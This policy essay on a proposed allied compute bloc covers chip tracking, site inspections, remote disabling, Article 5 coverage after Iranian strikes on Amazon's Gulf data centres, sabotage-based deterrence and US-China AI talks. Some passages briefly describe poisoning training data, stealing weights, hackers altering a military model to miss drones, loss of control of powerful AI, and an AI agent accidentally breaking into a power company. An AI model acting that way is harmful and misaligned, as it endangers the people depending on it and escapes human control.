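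Nvidia has since settled much of that argument itself. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells in a year. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

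### Inspectors and security standards

An inspector can see things that no signal reveals, such as an unlocked server room. Avellar considers site visits effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake. It makes sense to rely on location reports and send inspectors when something looks wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could also install their own cameras facing the chips to confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters any.

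The Commerce Department's export bureau has few staff and a small budget for checking compliance, and its technology is outdated. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to create work for only ten more people. Avellar suggests that the bureau accredit private auditors, but no such system exists.

Inspectors would also check security. The usual scale is RAND's, whose five levels run from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. An alliance could set the required level according to what a site holds. A data centre that stores an ally's frontier model needs to resist foreign intelligence services, while one that runs only open-weight models has no secret weights to protect. Inspectors can examine the locks, staff vetting and network connections, and hire experts to attempt a break-in. But a site that passes may become less secure soon afterwards, for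 example if it takes on a careless contractor.

So far, the United States has set such terms buyer by buyer. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". American officials monitor compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). A common standard would apply to data centres in Virginia as well as Abu Dhabi, and allies with data or models in Virginia could ask for the results of compliance checks there.

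### The fear of a remote switch

Hardware can report on its own use as well as its location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects data on chips' workload, power and errors. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool that customers install themselves, and said it could read data but not change how a chip works. Less than a year later, Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers, so an ally could reasonably wonder whether further changes will follow.

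The Chip Security Act would allow chips to be located but not disabled. Foster plans to propose to Congress next year that each advanced chip check that it has a valid licence before it runs, Infobae reports. Belfield describes a similar feature, in which a chip slows down or stops unless someone regularly renews its cryptographic permission. This would make stolen chips nearly worthless. But allies could no longer count on delivered chips to keep working in a dispute, because whoever signs the permissions could switch off the chips in an ally's hospitals or air-defence headquarters.

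Nvidia opposes building remote switches into chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it denies that its chips contain them and argues that adding them would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its point about hackers is a good one, because someone other than the US government might one day gain control of the switches.

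Some critics object even to location reports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the reports could weaken the security of allies that depend on American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that mandatory tracking gives an impression of American government control, whatever the technology does. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that location checks would let Washington approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling.

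Locating a chip and disabling it are separate functions, and allies could accept one without the other. But it is hard to prove that a chip has only the agreed function. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique is enough and recommends that neutral bodies check how companies make chips, with the most thorough checks for the most critical chips. Until such bodies exist, an alliance could at least ban remote disabling by treaty, publish the code of the location-reporting software and send the reports to a joint office instead of the US Commerce Department.

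### Military secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Even a simple record of how busy their chips are could reveal an upcoming operation, if activity always jumps the night before. A classified data centre may also have no outside connection, so its chips cannot respond to checks from a remote server.

The problem is old and extends beyond military secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would therefore limit inspections to the largest sites, where inspectors might check only a few random racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would vary the methods according to how sensitive a site is. It is much stricter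 in other ways, since inspectors would monitor chip use continuously and members would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

An alliance would probably have to exempt some military sites from inspection, but a blanket exemption would ruin the system because an exempt site with 100,000 H100s could complete the training run described above in a month. Instead, each member could close its military sites to inspectors up to an agreed number of chips, while the registry still counted every chip that went in.

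### Checking the supplier

To verify access, a joint office could record the date each new model became available to American users and to each ally. The record for 2026 would show that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited about three months for Mythos 5. The office could also send the same test questions from several countries to check that allies were getting the same model at the same speed. The chip registry would show whether American buyers had received chips ahead of their turn.

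These checks are cheap and reveal no military secrets, but good service in peacetime says little about what Washington would do in a crisis.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several public figures, including the UN secretary-general, suggested in 2023 that AI should have its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with equivalent tasks, which would grow in five stages:

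1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes share their methods and results.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at international summits.
4. The agency monitors compliance, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield's proposal for a separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency a means of enforcement. Members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed the AI agency's checks, just as members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not export nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China.

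The nuclear comparison holds well for the inputs. Frontier training, like uranium enrichment, needs rare equipment and large sites that use a lot of power. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to Belfield, controlled nuclear-related goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He argues that the training process is very physical, in response to critics who object that AI is intangible software. He is right about training, but the finished model is easy to copy.

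The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on what inspectors look for. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how enriched the uranium is. There is no similar measurement for a data centre, where the same chips can train a medical model one week and a targeting model the next. The IAEA also exists largely to prevent military use, whereas a military alliance would want its members to use AI for defence. The alliance's inspectors would therefore have to check how much computing power members use, who uses it and how well it is secured, rather than what it is used for.

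The IAEA was also slow. It opened in 1957, but its members did not agree on the standard terms for today's inspections until the early 1970s. A compute alliance that took as long would be writing rules for obsolete chips. Belfield mentions a quicker alternative, an organisation that certifies each country's regulator instead of inspecting sites itself. This suits allies that already trust one another's officials, but it is not suited to checking whether the United States is delivering promised access, because an American regulator would be judging its own government.

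### Responding to a breach

| Response | What the member loses | Risk for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Some privacy and reputation | The member plays for time |
| Suspended access | New chips, model updates or votes, until it complies | They lose its help while the dispute lasts |
| Expulsion | Everything the alliance supplies | They can no longer inspect the chips it already has |

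Members should first consult the government concerned, because most breaches will probably be accidental or committed by a company. The government may not have known about the breach, and it can prosecute the company under its own law. A deadline would stop it from using the talks to delay.

Suspension is the most useful penalty because the other members can reverse it. Belfield proposes restoring a country's chip imports once it complies again. The penalty also gets stronger with time, because a member that receives no new chips soon has a much smaller share of the alliance's compute. It would be better to withhold chips first and leave cyber-defence models running, since allies use much of the same software.

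Expulsion makes sense only when a member has become a security threat, such as by passing model weights to an enemy. It keeps new technology from the member, but the alliance can no longer monitor how the member uses the technology it already has.

None of these penalties works well against the United States. Its allies can't suspend its access to its own models, and an alliance that expelled it would lose most of its compute. The World Trade Organization has a better method, which lets an injured member suspend obligations of equal value. But the United States obstructed it by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in 2019. A compute alliance could avoid this by agreeing on the remedy in advance. For example, if the United States withheld a promised model for more than 14 days, allies could stop sending location reports and suspend tax breaks for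 American data centres without waiting for a ruling.

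## Defending shared compute, and how rival states respond

Inspections and penalties apply to an alliance's members. States outside it can attack its data centres, and on 1 March 2026 Iran showed how.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The day before, American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the data centre strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

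The explosions damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged them further. In the UAE, the authorities cut power to a group of Amazon's data centres to deal with a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services had outages.

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power, so that a fire or power cut in one zone does not stop the others. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. A customer that spread its work across two zones chosen at random had a one-in-three chance of losing both.

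Amazon urged customers to move critical work out of the region and warned that repairs would take a long time (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*). *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that some services were still disrupted ten days later, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because the site did work for the American military. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

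Collective defence of data centres would therefore need more than a promise to retaliate. Allies could place air defences around the largest sites, but those weapons would then be unavailable to protect air bases or cities. They could also promise to host one another's computing if sites are lost. Suppose an alliance has ten equal sites and wants its urgent computing to survive the loss of any two. That computing has to fit on the other eight, so it can use at most 80 percent of total capacity. With only three sites, the limit is a third. The remaining capacity in either case can go to work the alliance can interrupt.

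Spare chips abroad are useless without the data, so a bank or an air-defence headquarters has to copy its files to another country before an attack. Privacy or secrecy laws may forbid that. Estonia dealt with this in 2017 by agreeing with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government records in a data centre there, with legal protections similar to an embassy's.

### What Article 5 covers

Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause, obliges each member to help an ally that suffers an armed attack, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which can mean anything from sending equipment to going to war. NATO has invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

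The treaty does not require the target to belong to a government. The World Trade Center was a commercial office complex. The target's location matters much more. Article 6 limits the guarantee to members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and forces in and around those areas. Amazon's Gulf sites were outside the treaty area, as is Hawaii.

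NATO said in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2021 that several smaller ones might together amount to an armed attack. It has never published a threshold, and members decide case by case. In 2022 Albania's prime minister considered invoking Article 5 after Iranian hackers disrupted government services, but chose not to.

| Attack | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| A missile hits an American company's data centre in Finland | Article 5 applies, whoever owns the site |
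| A missile hits the same company's site in the UAE | Article 5 does not apply |
| Hackers disable an alliance model in a Finnish data centre | Article 5 may apply, depending on the effects |
| Hackers disable a site in Australia that runs a model for NATO headquarters | Unclear, because the site is outside the treaty area but the harm is inside it |
| An unidentified drone cuts the power to a data centre in Poland | Members would first have to agree who sent it and whether it was an armed attack |

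An attack that alters a model may be harder to classify than one that destroys it. If hackers made a model miss one type of drone, the data centre would keep running normally, and members might learn of the attack only after the drones got through.

If a data centre in Finland serves five allies, all five have a practical reason to respond to an attack on it. But one of them may have provoked the attack by using the site in a war the others opposed. A host that wants no part in a war can close its air bases, as Spain did over Iran, but it may not know that an ally is using a server on its territory to help choose targets.

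Exercises suggest that NATO members would hesitate. Res Publica, a Lithuanian organisation, describes one in which participants were told that a disruption had contributed to an airliner crash, killing civilians from several NATO countries. Most still concluded that vagueness, precedent and political risk would probably prevent the alliance from invoking Article 5. In another exercise, on simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks, NATO teams fell short of the coordination a real crisis would require, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. Both findings come from simulations, in which hesitation has no real consequences, but they give a small ally reason to ask for clearer terms.

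Members of a compute alliance could sign an agreement, separate from NATO, that names the protected sites, including some outside NATO's area, and specifies what help members would give after an attack, starting with spare computing capacity. Australia and Japan could sign it without joining NATO. The United States already has defence treaties with both, but those treaties do not oblige Canada or Germany to help Australia or Japan.

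### The Atlantic Council's workshop

Dominika Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) is the most detailed public study of attacks on NATO's AI. The Atlantic Council published it four weeks after the Gulf strikes, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded it. It combines a review of technology trends with expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and future scenarios.

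She divides military AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and considers how an enemy could attack each. It could poison training data, steal model weights, or sabotage a data centre's electricity and cooling. The experts thought the likeliest attacks were blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, feeding algorithms misleading information, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as the most vulnerable part of the system, because people fall for fake emails, trust software too readily and lose skills they no longer practise.

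The experts rated computing power the least vulnerable part. That may be right for a chip inside a drone, but the Gulf strikes are evidence that it is wrong for large data centres, which cannot move.

The workshop participants then discussed a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses by how likely each seemed to escalate the conflict.

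| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy; electronic warfare, such as jamming | Usually first, and often together |
| Conventional strikes; cyberattacks; lasers and microwave weapons | Next |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not immediately |
| A nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics | Least likely, most escalatory and unacceptable over NATO territory |

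Participants cared about the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and much less about whether the attacker had used AI. If governments think the same way, a data centre is vulnerable in a way a military base isn't, because few people work in it. Kunertova cites war-game research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. An enemy might similarly expect a mild response to a strike on a nearly empty building, even if it ran half of an alliance's logistics.

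Kunertova builds her scenarios from two questions: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

| | Adversaries feel no more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives a real advantage** | "Guarded opportunism": sabotage and cable-cutting grow, but stay below open war. She considers this the most plausible | "Brave new world": fast autonomous systems and new electromagnetic weapons make escalation likely |
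| **AI gives no decisive advantage** | "AI fatigue": a control case, and the least likely | "Minority report": hype drives an arms race |

"Minority report" is the most useful of these for a compute alliance, because in that scenario a bloc can frighten its rivals without gaining any military advantage.

The workshop is weak evidence of what governments would do. Kunertova does not say how many people took part, and the meeting's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking who said what. The participants were policy experts and scholars discussing one scenario in an unclassified setting, and they faced neither pressure from voters nor a real missile attack. She writes that the workshop "confirmed" that military AI is not escalatory, which is too strong, because it showed only that this group did not think so. Kunertova also warns that AI's speed and opacity can lead to accidental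 escalation, a risk that a calm discussion in Washington is poorly suited to test.

Her advice on infrastructure is sounder. She recommends spreading data centres across more locations, treating them as critical infrastructure and rehearsing the use of backup systems. She also wants the allies to agree on what would trigger a response but keep the exact thresholds secret from their enemies.

### Whether a compute bloc deters or provokes

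*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, argues that alliances with more control over their own AI will hold the strategic advantage, which is the basic argument for a bloc. A rival is less likely to start a war it expects to lose. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that developing advanced AI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Her title, "Racing Toward Clarity", suggests that uncertainty is part of the danger.

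*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* takes nearly the opposite view of clarity. A state that expects to lose the race could see defeat as a threat to its existence and turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. One side's confidence that it will win could also set off a war. Clarity therefore probably helps if it shows that nobody can win outright, but evidence that a particular side will win is dangerous.

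A simple calculation shows how an alliance affects a rival's choice. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the alliance will dominate it if left alone, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, L the loss from being dominated, and W the cost of the war that follows a strike. An attack looks worthwhile if:

q × s × L > W

With invented numbers, and L set at 100:

| Situation | q | s | q × s × L | W | Does attacking look worthwhile? |
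|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alliance has a small lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | No |
| The alliance pulls ahead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| It pulls ahead and disperses its data centres | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 20 | No |
| It pulls ahead and all members promise to fight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | No |

Pooling compute can raise q, which makes an attack more tempting, while dispersal and a defence guarantee make an attack less tempting. The danger is greatest when the alliance has pulled ahead but has not yet dispersed its sites or agreed to defend them. An alliance that builds one enormous site first, because that is the quickest way to train a frontier model, therefore gives its rival both a reason to attack and an easy target.

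A rival can also respond by building faster, which is much less risky than attacking. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that American restrictions will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Restrictions can therefore both slow a rival and strengthen its determination, and it may take a decade to learn which effect was larger.

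### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will stop one another from racing too far ahead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In their view, if one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none tries. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

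The threats escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for such attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against those of Iran and North Korea. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. The cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges also only delayed its programme.

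*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. Visibility is a serious problem because satellite images don't reveal what a data centre is computing. In the Cold War, each side could wait for evidence of a launch before retaliating, but under MAIM a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on its own, possibly mistaken, estimate of a foreign research project.

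The ability to sabotage may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would be left as a threat. A state that suspected its rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

An alliance faces a dilemma because MAIM works only if frontier projects stay vulnerable, while collective defence is meant to make them less so. Better protection against spies and hackers, which allies want for good reasons, also takes away rivals' milder options for sabotage. Allies could partly address this by keeping frontier training away from the data centres that support hospitals and air defence, so that an attack on a training run would do less harm to everyone else, but commercial clouds often host both together.

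A country that hosts frontier AI training would become one of the most likely targets of an attack. Hannah Merchant proposes that Australia attract this work to gain influence in Washington. Doing so would increase the military risk to Australia, so it should ask for air defence and a role in crisis planning in return.

### A model with three endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 analysis, examines what happens if states do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI. It assumes that access to AI capabilities will outweigh every other factor in world politics, and that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

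An example with invented numbers shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose two projects have capabilities of 60 and 50, so the leader is 20 percent ahead. If both grow by 50 percent a year, the lead stays at 20 percent. But suppose better AI speeds up research, so the first grows by 60 percent and the second by 50 percent. After a year they reach 96 and 75, and the lead is 28 percent. If their growth rates then rise to 96 and 75 percent, the lead reaches 43 percent a year later.

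On these assumptions the superpowers race with heavy state support, and the race ends in one of three ways:

- One state gains a decisive advantage over all others.
- People lose control of a powerful AI system, which leads to human extinction or permanent loss of power.
- A state that is falling behind attacks the leader's programme, and a major war follows.

War is most likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, since the weaker side can then see that its position will get worse. But MAIM needs the same visibility to be stable. Visibility helps if states act on it early, while a warning or minor sabotage would still be enough. It makes war more likely if the weaker side realizes its position is worsening only when a large attack is its last chance.

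In the model, middle powers can make a "Vassal's Wager" by allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins. The superpower must build superintelligent AI first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If an ally put the chance of success at 70 percent for each step, given success at the previous ones, the chance of all three would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. Even if all three succeeded, the ally would have no protection against the superpower.

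Much of the model's bleakness comes from its assumptions. The average gap of seven months between American and Chinese AI models does not suggest that a lead can only grow, though AI had not automated most AI research in the years measured. The model also assumes that middle powers mostly cannot pressure superpowers on their own. That is fair for most individual countries, but those that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain could act together. If progress levels off before AI automates research, the model's forecasts become much less certain, as the analysis acknowledges.

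### China's alternative

China says it opposes technology blocs. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it rejected "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules and standards. Li warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

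At the same Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators argued that this had worried Washington into seeking talks.

The offer appeals most to countries that an American-led bloc leaves out. A government that can't get enough Nvidia chips can still download Chinese models and perhaps get help running them. But China has been less open than its language suggests. It put export controls on rare earths in 2025, and its commerce ministry has reportedly discussed restricting the country's best AI models. To compete for these countries, an alliance would have to offer them something useful, such as affordable computing time, and not just criticize China's motives.

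### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. It also did not rule out using AI in other parts of the nuclear system, such as early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the people making that decision.

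Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability", but according to Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026), the two governments' accounts show that they meant different things by it. In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries' armed forces were to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

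Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

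| Meeting | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Verification, and AI elsewhere in nuclear systems |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | What the phrase means |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human role in major military actions, by the American account | What is "major", and what the human has to do |

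According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or be monitored. A commander who approves only the first of a thousand AI-selected strikes could count as "involved". Automatically shooting down incoming missiles might not count as a major action, although a mistake could start a war.

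The incident channel looks more useful, even without verification. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. Beijing might not believe the message, but without a channel Washington would have no designated contact to send it to.

### Negotiating with a rival while restricting it

The United States is already restricting China's access to chips while holding talks with it. On 16 November it published new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its AI, according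 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two policies are compatible if the talks cover things that help both sides without closing the technology gap. A warning about a runaway agent does not help China build a better model. Exchanging test methods is riskier, because developers can also use a detailed test for dangerous capabilities as a target. The Cold War is an encouraging precedent, because COCOM's export controls stayed in force while Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed their main arms treaties.

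In December 1979, NATO members agreed to station 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and, in the same decision, offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. A committee of allied officials met regularly to discuss the American negotiating position. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all their land-based missiles of that range, with inspections on both sides.

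A compute alliance could copy the method by announcing chip controls together with the conditions for relaxing them, such as inspections at the largest Chinese data centres. China would then have something to gain by cooperating, and members would know what had to happen before the controls were relaxed. Verification would be harder than with missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. Relaxing the controls would also be hard to reverse, because chips already delivered would keep working.

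The committee may be the easier part to copy, and allies need it now. In its bilateral dialogue with China, the United States could trade away controls that the Netherlands and Japan adopted at American request and at their own companies' expense. It could also agree to a definition of "human involvement" that doesn't match NATO's rules. To prevent this, allies would need to see American proposals before China does, but they would not need to join the talks.
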